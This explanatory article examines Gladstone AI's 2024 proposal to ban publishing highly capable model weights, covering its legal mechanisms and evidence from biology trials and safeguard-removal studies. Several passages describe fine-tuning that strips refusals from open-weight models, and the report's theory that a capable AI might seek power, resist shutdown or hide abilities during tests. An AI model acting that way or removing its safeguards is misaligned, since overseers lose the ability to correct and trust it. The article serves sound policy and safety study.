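# Gladstone AI's 2024 proposal to outlaw publishing the weights of highly capable AI models

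## The report, its authors and the terms of the debate

In late 2022 the US State Department hired a small consultancy, Gladstone AI, to assess the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and propose a government response. Gladstone published its report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), on 11 March 2024. In it, Gladstone recommended export controls, a new licensing agency and, in time, new international law. It also recommended that authorities "urgently" consider making it illegal for companies that train powerful AI models to post them online for anyone to download, with jail as a possible penalty, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the article that broke the news.

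### Weights, open weights and open source

A large language model, such as GPT-4, which ran behind ChatGPT in early 2024, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that tells a computer how to combine them. Software sets the weights during training. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and the software compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. After enough rounds, the weights hold whatever the model has learned. TIME described the weights as a model's "inner workings", which is fair in that the model cannot run without them, but the file contains only billions of numbers, with no explanation of what any of them does.

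Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4. *On the Gladstone Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's (2024) section-by-section reading of the plan, cites an outside estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 21 followed by 24 zeros.

Very few organisations can afford a training run of that size, but changing an existing model is far cheaper. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small, carefully chosen set of examples to change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts. A developer fine-tunes its chatbot to refuse requests for help with a crime, but someone else who has the weights can remove those refusals with more fine-tuning.

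Control over a model depends largely on who holds its weights. Most of the best-known developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Because users' requests are processed on the company's computers, the company can filter them, close accounts, or change the model at any time. OpenAI offered GPT-4 this way, and Anthropic did the same with its Claude models. Other developers, including Meta, have posted weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run such an open-weight model in private, alter it, and pass on copies that the developer cannot recall. The Centre for Future Generations writes in *Beyond the binary* that models "cannot be contained" after release.

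Users value the same freedom. In a submission to the US government, Stanford University's CRFM, RegLab and HAI argued that widely available weights let people adapt models to their own purposes, make the technology easier to inspect and add competition. The Trump administration later made a similar case in its 2025 AI Action Plan, writing that many businesses and government bodies hold data too sensitive to send to an outside vendor, and that academics often need a model's weights to run rigorous experiments on it. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* reproduces the plan's passage on open models with comments.

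The administration used "open-source" and "open-weight" side by side in that passage and gave one description for both, but the terms mean different things. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone may read the human-written code, change it and redistribute it. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that the term has no such settled meaning for AI models. A developer may publish only a paper with basic technical information, or may release the weights, the training data and the code. An open-weight model falls between these two. Its users can run and modify it, but without the data and the training code they cannot check what went into it or rebuild it from scratch.

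Harris and his co-authors wrote "open-access" for models with downloadable weights. Much of the press wrote "open source", and this widened the apparent target. To a programmer, open source means the Linux operating system and most of the tools of the trade. A prohibition on publishing the weights of very capable AI models would touch none of that. (The authors did raise limits on publishing some AI research, but as a separate idea.)

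### How the State Department came to pay for it

Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers with graduate degrees in physics. In 2016 they founded an AI company, which went through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up programme then run by Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI. They told VentureBeat that they first had doubts with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and serious ones a year later with GPT-3, when they became convinced that models would keep improving as developers made them larger. After checking this view with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other laboratories, they left their company and spent a year studying AI safety and briefing defence and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain.

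The third co-author, Mark Beall, had been the first director of strategy and policy at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to *Mark Beall*, his staff biography at the Thunderbird School of Global Management. He had also worked at Amazon Web Services. He co-founded Gladstone with the brothers and was its first chief executive. VentureBeat dates the founding to 2022, but GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with Jeremie Harris, implies 2021, which fits better with the briefings.

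The brothers told TIME that officials at those briefings repeatedly agreed the risks were significant, then said another team or department was responsible for them. In late 2021 Gladstone found an office that accepted the job, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams work across agencies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. After hearing from Jeremie Harris and Beall, the bureau put out a tender in October 2022 for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the tender, and public records that TIME consulted show a $250,000 contract and date the commission to November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jeremie Harris gives October, presumably counting from the tender. The department did not tell TIME what it decided about adding AI to the risks it monitors.

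Gladstone raised the alarm and then won the contract to assess it. The firm makes its money running technical briefings on AI for government employees, and parts of the plan call for heavy spending on educating officials about AI. Jeremie Harris answered the general worry about conflicts of interest in VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*. He said that security agencies routinely commission such reports when they lack the expertise themselves, and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with a stake in the result. Both points are reasonable, and in 2022 few firms could have done the work. Still, the commission is evidence only that one bureau wanted the question studied, and doesn't confirm the report's conclusions.

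Officials who had dealt with the firm rated it highly. Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, credited the Gladstone team with preparing the department's leadership for generative AI well before ChatGPT, though he said so in Gladstone AI's own press release.

The authors spent thirteen months on the plan and spoke to more than 200 people. They list officials from the American, British and Canadian governments, large cloud-computing providers, AI safety organisations, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the "frontier labs", their term for the companies building the most advanced general-purpose systems. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the team also sought out people sceptical of AI risk and held workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass destruction tried to find flaws in the analysis and recommendations.

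The report's 200 conversations were not a survey. Mowshowitz, who shares much of the authors' alarm, complained that they cite only the worries of three people to support one central claim, that the labs lack the means to keep control of their own systems. A sceptic could fairly assume that these were the three most worried of the 200. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of the people asked thought their lab was unprepared. Without such figures, the interviews show that some people inside the companies were seriously concerned, but not how common that concern was.

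Gladstone delivered the plan to the State Department on 26 February 2024 and published it two weeks later. By then Beall had left to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC, or campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It launched the day the plan was published and aimed to get AI safety legislation passed before the end of the year. Jeremie Harris, by then Gladstone's chief executive, said that the group was entirely independent of Gladstone and that his firm had no part in the timing. His brother Edouard Harris, the chief technology officer, is the plan's lead author. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, the brothers argued that a deadly AI accident was more likely than a treaty to bring the United States and China to an agreement.

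In a disclaimer on the plan's first page, Harris and colleagues state that the views are their own and not those of the State Department or the US government. In *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, CNN's Matt Egan reports that a department official repeated the point while confirming that the department had commissioned the work. Even a careful reader like Mowshowitz refers in passing to "a government-backed report", although the government only paid for the plan and never adopted it.

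### Five lines of effort

The authors worry about two dangers. One is weaponization, meaning that someone uses an AI system to carry out, say, a biological or cyber attack. The other is loss of control, in which a system becomes too capable for its makers to contain. Against both they propose five "lines of effort":

1. For the next one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to follow advanced AI, impose interim safeguards on developers and control the supply chain, including chips.
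2. Agencies would train their staff, agree on warning signs and draw up contingency plans.
3. The government would fund research on AI safety and develop standards.
4. Congress would create a licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), and a regime of civil and criminal liability. The agency would oversee what the authors call "responsible AI development and adoption" safeguards, or RADA safeguards.
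5. The United States would seek to write these safeguards into international law, with an international agency to verify them and a joint supply-chain regime with allies.

The proposal to outlaw publishing weights is not a prominent part of the report. The thirteen-page executive summary omits it from the listed actions and mentions open-access models only once, in a list of difficulties, as a reason why AI technology is especially prone to proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors than anyone can watch or deter. The recommendation appears in the full document, which readers had to request from Gladstone. Those who had not requested it had to rely on one sentence in TIME, in a paragraph that also covers a legal limit on training compute, government permission for new frontier models, tighter chip controls and money for safety research. TIME's advance copy had 247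 pages, while Mowshowitz counts 284, or 161 without the acknowledgements and references.

Harris and his colleagues were more cautious than the headlines suggested. They called the recommendations "semi-flexible", warned that too much regulation could harm innovation, and wrote that some of their proposals might be flawed and needed vetting by specialists.

### Washington in March 2024

The federal government already had a much milder policy on very large models. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4, but they did not need permission. Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at CSIS, told TIME that American policy used compute thresholds to trigger transparency and other requirements, never to make a training run illegal. He thought a change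 "quite unlikely" without some outside shock. When Egan asked the White House about the Gladstone plan, a spokesperson pointed to the executive order and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The government had not yet decided whether to restrict open weights when Gladstone published its plan. The executive order had told the Commerce Department to study what it called dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, meaning general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses that anyone can download. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, was still studying whether such models called for any restriction, and would later advise the government to collect evidence first. Another department had paid for Gladstone's plan, which urged officials to consider a ban.

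## What the report would forbid, and how it would punish violations

According to TIME, Gladstone AI's report recommended that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, which a new agency would choose. The proposal on publishing weights was much weaker: it urged authorities to consider a ban, with jail as a possible penalty. That leaves open which authority would act, how powerful a model would have to be, and whether anyone would go to prison.

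Gladstone evidently wanted a ban on open-sourcing advanced weights, though it asked officials only to consider one. TIME's reporter writes of a recommendation to outlaw the practice. Edouard Harris told him it was "an extremely challenging recommendation to make" and that the team had spent a lot of time looking for ways around it.

Harris gave a milder account in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines to avoid catastrophic AI risks*. He wanted early controls and time to learn how dangerous someone could make an open-access model, so that developers could keep releasing larger ones safely. He added that nobody yet knew how to assess that danger, so although the controls sound temporary, they had no obvious end.

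Harris and colleagues leave the ban out of the executive summary, but they list the legal measures that could produce one: mandatory safeguards for developers, a licensing agency, and criminal and civil liability. In June 2024 Gladstone AI issued a policy guide for Congress with a press release that called for licensing, liability and whistleblower protection, again without mentioning a ban on publishing weights.

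Under the plan, a company that published the weights of a very capable model could break the law even without a separate ban on publishing, because doing so would violate other duties. Interim executive rules, licence conditions, civil liability and criminal law could each make publication unlawful. This account relies on Mowshowitz's paraphrases of these clauses in *On the Gladstone Report*, so the original wording may be narrower or broader.

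### Interim rules from the executive branch

The executive branch would impose the earliest restrictions, a set of interim RADA safeguards for developers, without a new law. Harris and colleagues want an AI Safety Task Force, drawn from several agencies, to oversee these safeguards. VentureBeat describes the developers as "U.S. entities".

According to Mowshowitz, the authors take as their model the voluntary policies that some labs already had, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, in which the company promises stronger precautions as its models become more capable. The authors would extend such duties across the supply chain, and they want the interim rules to largely match the later licensing system. If so, from the day the rules took effect, a developer above the threshold would have to secure its weights and could not post them.

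Mowshowitz mentions no separate penalty for this stage. Any penalty would have to come from whatever existing law the president relied on. The plan is weak here, because the authors name four laws that might give the president the authority but concede that these might not apply. One is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used that act to require developers to report their largest training runs, but forbidding a company to publish a model's weights is a much bigger step than making it report a training run.

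*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat limits on AI development, concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could run an approval scheme for AI models. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. A rule that stopped Meta from releasing its next model would probably count as such a matter.

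If the government can't impose the safeguards, the report proposes that it ask the labs to adopt them voluntarily. Mowshowitz thought this was unlikely to work. He didn't expect the leading developers to pause voluntarily, or cloud providers to cooperate, without much stronger evidence of danger. He thought most labs might agree to something like Anthropic's policy, but that the government might need to compel others, such as Meta. This is a serious gap for open weights, because a voluntary scheme would fail with the companies that publish them.

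### Licences from a new agency

The permanent system, under FAISA, would take four years or more to set up. Developers would then need the agency's permission to train and deploy any model above a certain threshold, TIME reports. Above a higher threshold, nobody could train a model, so there would be no weights to publish. The report's worked example sorts models into four tiers by computing power or a test score, with heavier duties in the higher tiers.

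The conditions of the licence would make publication unlawful. Mowshowitz reasons that one condition would obviously be to stop others from stealing the weights, and that a company cannot meet it while offering the weights to everyone. The report supports him when it describes a leak of weights from the third tier as "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". The risk is the same whether a thief or the company puts the weights online.

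He assumes developers could publish models freely in the lowest tier and not at all in the third. The second tier is unclear, and he thinks the agency would have to set a cutoff within it. For a developer hoping to publish a mid-sized model, the position of that cutoff would be the most important part of the scheme.

The direct sanction would be the loss or refusal of a licence. This would be a serious penalty for a company with a long-term business, because it could not lawfully train its next large model. A group that wanted to publish one model and then disband would have much less to lose.

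In its June 2024 guide, Gladstone AI went further. It wanted licences for hardware makers and data centre operators as well as developers, and it argued that developers should show "with high confidence" that a model will be safe and secure before they begin to build it. An open-weight model would find it very hard to pass this test. The developer would have to show, before training, that the model would stay safe after strangers had fine-tuned it, and Edouard Harris had said three months earlier that nobody knew how to establish this. An agency that applied the test strictly would refuse nearly every application for an open-weight model, even if Congress had passed no law against open weights.

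The authors worried most about harm to innovation where the rules burdened small organisations, according to a passage quoted by VentureBeat. They left the agency to set the thresholds, which it could raise as evidence of safety built up or lower if existing models proved dangerous.

Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024) goes through a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would also create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, require permits, impose civil and criminal liability, and grant emergency powers. The shared agency name suggests that licensing of this kind was a familiar idea among people worried about AI in 2024, though it doesn't prove that Gladstone or the bill's drafters borrowed from the other.

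### Civil liability for failing to protect weights

Licensing would bind only those who need a licence, but the report would also let people sue the creators of AI systems for breaching a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. According to Mowshowitz's summary of section 4.2.1, creators would have to prevent inadvertent harm, stop their systems from breaking into other people's, safeguard the configuration of advanced models, including their weights, and maintain security against unauthorised use.

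A company that posts its model's weights has not safeguarded them, and it cannot prevent unauthorised use because it can no longer see who is using the model. If someone then used the model to do serious damage, the victims could cite the release as the company's breach of duty.

The report includes this route because, in its view, courts have no way under existing law to hold an open model's creator liable if a criminal uses the model to do great harm. Mowshowitz agrees that this would be a problem once models become dangerous enough, though he didn't think they were in 2024. He describes the proposal as strict liability combined with a ban on open weights. Strict liability is harsher than an ordinary duty of care because the victim only has to show that the company's product caused the harm, not that the company was careless.

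Because the penalty here is financial, a developer confident that its model is harmless could publish and accept the risk of paying damages later, if no licence forbade it. Mowshowitz likes this feature and suggests that it could replace very low compute thresholds. Under the proposal, a developer could also choose to enter the third tier, accepting its stricter duties in return for protection from strict liability. That option suits a company that sells access to its model, but not one that wants to publish the weights, since third-tier developers would presumably have to keep them private.

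Damages also deter only people who can pay them. A start-up or a university group could never cover the cost of a large disaster, so it might publish anyway. One remedy is compulsory insurance, which the economist Robin Hanson has proposed. Mowshowitz notes that the plan does not include it. An insurer would have to estimate the danger of a release and charge for it, so the developer would pay some of the cost before any harm occurred.

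Harris and colleagues want legislation to define who is legally responsible for accidents and weaponization "across all levels of the AI supply chain". It could cover chip makers and cloud companies, and perhaps the websites that host model files.

### Criminal penalties

Financial penalties and lost licences might not stop a determined violator, so section 4.2.2 of the report also proposes criminal penalties. Mowshowitz says the report reserves these for brazen or very damaging violations, which it would make felonies, the more serious class of crime in American law, usually punishable by more than a year in prison. The offences he discusses include continuing after an order to stop and breaching the conditions of a licence.

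The jail term that made the proposal notorious would probably cover some open releases. If FAISA licensed a company to train a large model on condition that it protect the weights, and the company published them anyway, prosecutors who judged the breach serious enough could charge a felony. The same would apply to a developer that released a model after being ordered not to. Neither TIME nor Mowshowitz says how long the sentence would be, or whether it would fall on the executives who approved a release or the engineer who uploaded the file.

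Mowshowitz supports the principle, arguing that if the stakes include human extinction, it is reasonable to treat ignoring a direct order to stop as a felony. But he found the list of offences as a whole too aggressive and wanted Congress to cut it back and define each offence carefully.

### Emergency powers

All these rules apply to developers whose models the authorities have already classified. But an emergency could involve a model that looked safe when the agency licensed it. Gladstone AI therefore proposes powers in section 4.2.3 that depend on events rather than on a model's size. DailyAI, a news site, quotes their purpose as "rapid response to fast-moving threats".

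By Mowshowitz's account, the emergency powers would let the government suspend a developer's licence, order it to switch off particular abilities or take particular precautions, and, in the extreme case, impose a general moratorium. If the order later proved unjustified, the developer could sue for its economic losses. Mowshowitz writes that emergency powers should always make one nervous, and he dislikes the report's framing of them, but he still wants the government to be able to make a company stop while officials work out what is wrong.

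The right to sue gives officials a reason to hesitate before shutting down a profitable product. It protects large companies better than small ones, which might go bankrupt before winning their cases.

The emergency powers would lose most of their force once a model's weights were published, which is an argument for acting before publication. Suppose users discover that a licensed model gives reliable help with making a pathogen. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the agency can order the company to disable it, and everyone loses access the same day. If the company has published the weights, it can take down its download page and stop work on the next version, but people who already have the file can keep using it. Mowshowitz reports that Gladstone AI dismisses controls on the distribution or use of open models as unworkable (section 5.5.1), and he adds that the only way to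 contain such a model is not to release it.

### Limits on publishing research

The authors also suggested that the new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing power. As TIME explains, a limit on computing power would then work less and less well, and might eventually become an impractical way to control advanced AI.

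The wording was cautious, and the authors did not treat the idea as a settled part of the plan. They conceded that such controls might harm the American AI industry and might prove unfeasible.

The examples in section 4.1.4, which Mowshowitz lists, show how far the restriction could extend. FlashAttention speeds up a central step in a language model's calculations by moving less data inside the chip. Direct preference optimisation is a simpler way to fine-tune a model on people's preferences. AutoGPT is a program that lets a language model work through a long task without someone prompting every step. Only FlashAttention makes a large training run much cheaper. AutoGPT gets more out of an existing model without any training, so the authors were evidently thinking of research on AI capabilities in general.

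The authors were also worried that work like this often happens outside the major labs. Most academics and hobbyists would be unaffected by a licensing rule for large training runs, but controls on papers and code would affect them directly. Mowshowitz understood the motive but thought the authors pushed it too far. A commenter on his post pointed out that limiting computing power would give researchers a much stronger reason to find methods that use less of it, increasing the research the agency would be trying to hold back.

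Secrecy has occasionally worked. Mark and Scher recount how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, held back results that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work very well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But the physicists were a small community who chose to keep quiet in wartime, and their secret held partly because of the Germans' mistake. AI researchers are far more numerous, work in many countries and usually post their papers online within weeks.

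### Vague offences, prior restraint and free speech

Mowshowitz thought the offence of breaching "the conditions" of a licence sounded potentially vague. Vagueness is a serious fault in criminal law, because American courts can strike down a criminal statute if an ordinary person could not tell what it forbids. A ban on publishing model weights would certainly need to define the models it covers more precisely than "powerful".

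The authors left such details open deliberately. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that they had tried to build frameworks that would age well, with some details to be filled in according to the state of AI at the time. This flexibility is sensible for an agency's rules, which have to keep up with a fast-moving technology, but much less so for an offence punishable by prison. Congress could address this by limiting the felony to people who defy a written order or a specific term of their own licence. The agency could then update its rules as often as it liked, and each developer would still know exactly what it must not do. Congress would need to create a separate offence, with a threshold written into it, for anyone who had never applied for a licence.

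Mowshowitz thinks most objections to licensing come down to the view that the state should punish harm when it happens and not make people ask permission first. He answers that some of the possible harms are too large to repair afterwards. He also argues that early control would be less burdensome in the long run. If dangerous models spread, the government would have to regulate every device capable of running or fine-tuning one, which would intrude on far more people than licensing a few large developers. This is persuasive if such models are coming soon and the government can identify them. Mowshowitz himself says the best argument against regulation is that governments do it badly, and that safety rules may end up serving the largest companies. He criticizes the report for not answering either point, although he believes the danger justifies the attempt.

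American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order forbidding speech in advance, is invalid. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether even ordinary software is speech, so the status of weights is uncertain. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, because they are instructions to a machine and engineers don't use them to express ideas to one another. Critics can reply that a language model exists to produce language, so its functional parts can't be separated from its expressive ones. Even if a court accepted that reply, Mark and Scher believe a licensing scheme could survive, provided it had clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal to the courts, and the government had to justify each refusal. An outright prohibition or a moratorium would be riskier. Controls on research would face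 the hardest test, under which the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government failed that test over the Pentagon Papers in 1971. In 1979 it persuaded a district court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after another newspaper published the material. Mark and Scher acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated that AI could cause comparable destruction.

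If they are right, Gladstone's licensing route has a better chance in court than the separate ban, which received more press coverage. Much would depend on how clear the licensing standards were. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group that wants federal rules for frontier developers, wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, officials are already going further than Gladstone proposed, by blocking releases without the published standards that a FAISA licence would have needed.

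## Why the authors saw published weights as a security risk

In their executive summary, Harris and colleagues write that the spread of AI capabilities makes both weaponization and loss of control more dangerous. Publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities faster than anything else a developer can do. Together with what Edouard Harris told reporters, the plan's case for acting before release comes down to five premises:

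1. People could turn advanced models into weapons, or the models could escape their makers' control.
2. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards.
3. Tests before release cannot show that a dangerous capability is absent, and someone may add one later.
4. Nobody can undo a release.
5. Courts cannot hold the developer liable for what strangers do with the model.

If all five premises hold, the government has to act before a developer publishes weights because, the authors argue in section 5.5.1, it can do very little afterwards. Much of the useful evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, after the plan came out, and it supports some premises much better than others.

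### Weapons and loss of control

In a passage TIME quoted, the authors said they expected advanced systems to help people "design and even execute catastrophic biological, chemical, or cyber attacks". Their examples included software that finds unknown security flaws by itself and AI that helps design bioweapons. VentureBeat noted that no system at the time could fully carry out such an attack, so the authors were predicting future capabilities.

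Researchers have tested the biological part of this risk most carefully. For years they relied mainly on written tests, and leading models now beat specialists on some of them. But written tests don't show whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience.

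The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

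Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

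There were signs of a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI help made success less likely, to 2.62.

This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but it doesn't show that they gave no help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The core sequence results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

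The trial also leaves out much that matters for open weights. Hong and colleagues switched off the classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous exchanges, which made the participants' access more like that of someone who holds the weights. But nobody retrained the models for the task, which an attacker with the weights could do. The participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, whereas a trained biologist would ask better questions and notice wrong answers. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

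Gladstone AI had less evidence for the risk of losing control of an AI system. In section 0.5.1.3 of its plan, it accepted that the size of this risk was uncertain and that, without direct evidence either way, it had to rely on theory. According to that theory, a very capable system with the wrong goal would probably seek power and resist shutdown, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. Publishing the weights would increase the risk, because no single organisation could switch off every copy.

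An AI system that its makers cannot contain is dangerous even on the company's own servers, and a ban on publishing its weights does not address that danger. To address loss of control, the authors relied mainly on their proposed legal limit on training compute. The security case against open weights therefore depends mostly on the risk of weaponization.

### How easily safeguards come off

The authors told TIME that they were swayed by how easily and cheaply users could strip the guardrails from a model once they had its weights. They were right about trained refusals, the usual safeguard. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI report that after some further training, the company's open-weight model gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and was as capable as before.

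Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, mostly without success. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance* that further training could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). The likely reason is that refusal training teaches a model to withhold information but doesn't remove that information from the model.

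O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to keep a model from ever learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on an ordinary collection of text, and for the others they first filtered out documents on that kind of biology. In the strictest version, they dropped every document with two or more terms from a list of warning words, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

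The researchers then tested the models with biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They had to discard many questions from the standard test because always choosing the longest answer could score 46%. The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on the remaining questions, and about as well on unrelated subjects. They still resisted learning this material after up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood.

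The authors' second premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, because developers may be able to build some safeguards that are hard to remove, though it is unclear how hard. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. The fairly harmless material they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

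Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a web search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information by searching may not gain much from the model anyway. A second technique, circuit breaking, helps by disrupting how a model processes harmful topics, but all of the defences failed when the researchers combined different kinds of attack. The models were also small, weaker than others of their size, and tested with multiple-choice questions. The researchers left it to later work to establish whether filtering works in larger models.

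OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that light filtering achieves little. The company removed some hazardous text and cut several biology-related datasets by about half, yet Wallace and colleagues found the model was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Cybersecurity skills are probably even harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it, so a developer could hardly filter out one use without damaging the other.

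### What tests before release can show

In section 0.5.1.6 of the plan, the authors argue that months of trouble-free use on a company's own servers are weak evidence that a model would be safe with its weights in public hands. Edouard Harris told TIME that an open model could become dangerous later "even if it looks safe". In section 3.2.1, the authors give several reasons to distrust tests. Testers cannot cover everything a model might do or predict which abilities will emerge, and those who want a particular result can manipulate the tests. A very capable model might also recognize that it is being tested and hide what it can do.

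OpenAI tried to deal with part of this problem before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what an altered version could do. Wallace and colleagues instead took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but could not train one like it from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training system to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

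They compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. It was still much worse than specialists at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity, where the model scored below o3 on every test and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

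Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The exercise partly answers Edouard Harris's complaint that nobody knew how to assess the danger of an open model. A developer with enough money and skill can now make a serious estimate, but only of the worst that one team could do in a limited time. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because their training data was narrow, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the material that OpenAI had filtered out. People who download the weights can keep trying for years, using methods invented later. OpenAI was also testing its own product, although it brought in outsiders for some of the work.

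The estimate also goes out of date quickly. Closed models have moved well beyond o3 since August 2025, and open ones tend to follow. The Centre for Future Generations wrote in early 2026 that open-weight models were rapidly closing the gap, and O'Brien and colleagues estimated that they trail closed models by six to twelve months. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, though only as a precaution. If the lag held, open models would have matched it by about the middle of 2026. Wallace and colleagues themselves thought that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

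### No way back, and nobody to sue

Hardly anyone disputes that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that nobody can withdraw all the existing copies of a model, a line O'Brien and colleagues use to open their paper. Edouard Harris told TIME that if a published model turned out to be dangerous, "all you can do is just take the damage".

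This gives a developer a good reason to wait. It can publish private weights later if the model proves harmless, but it can't withdraw published weights if the model proves dangerous. The argument is strongest when the possible harm is enormous and nobody knows how likely it is. Harris and colleagues thought the risks of advanced AI were severe, uncertain and irreversible, so they asked for "a wide margin of safety."

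Published weights cannot be recalled, but that alone does not make releasing them a bad idea, since a chemistry textbook cannot be recalled either. Delaying a release also leaves researchers and businesses without the model. Many users value the permanence of a release because no company can withdraw or change a model they depend on.

Keeping the weights private also leaves security risks. In section 0.5.1.7, the authors acknowledged that people can use prompts to get around a closed model's rules, and that a rival can use its answers to train a cheaper copy. They also worried that poor security at the labs would let someone steal the most advanced models. A ban on publishing would therefore do little good unless the labs also secured the weights, as the plan required.

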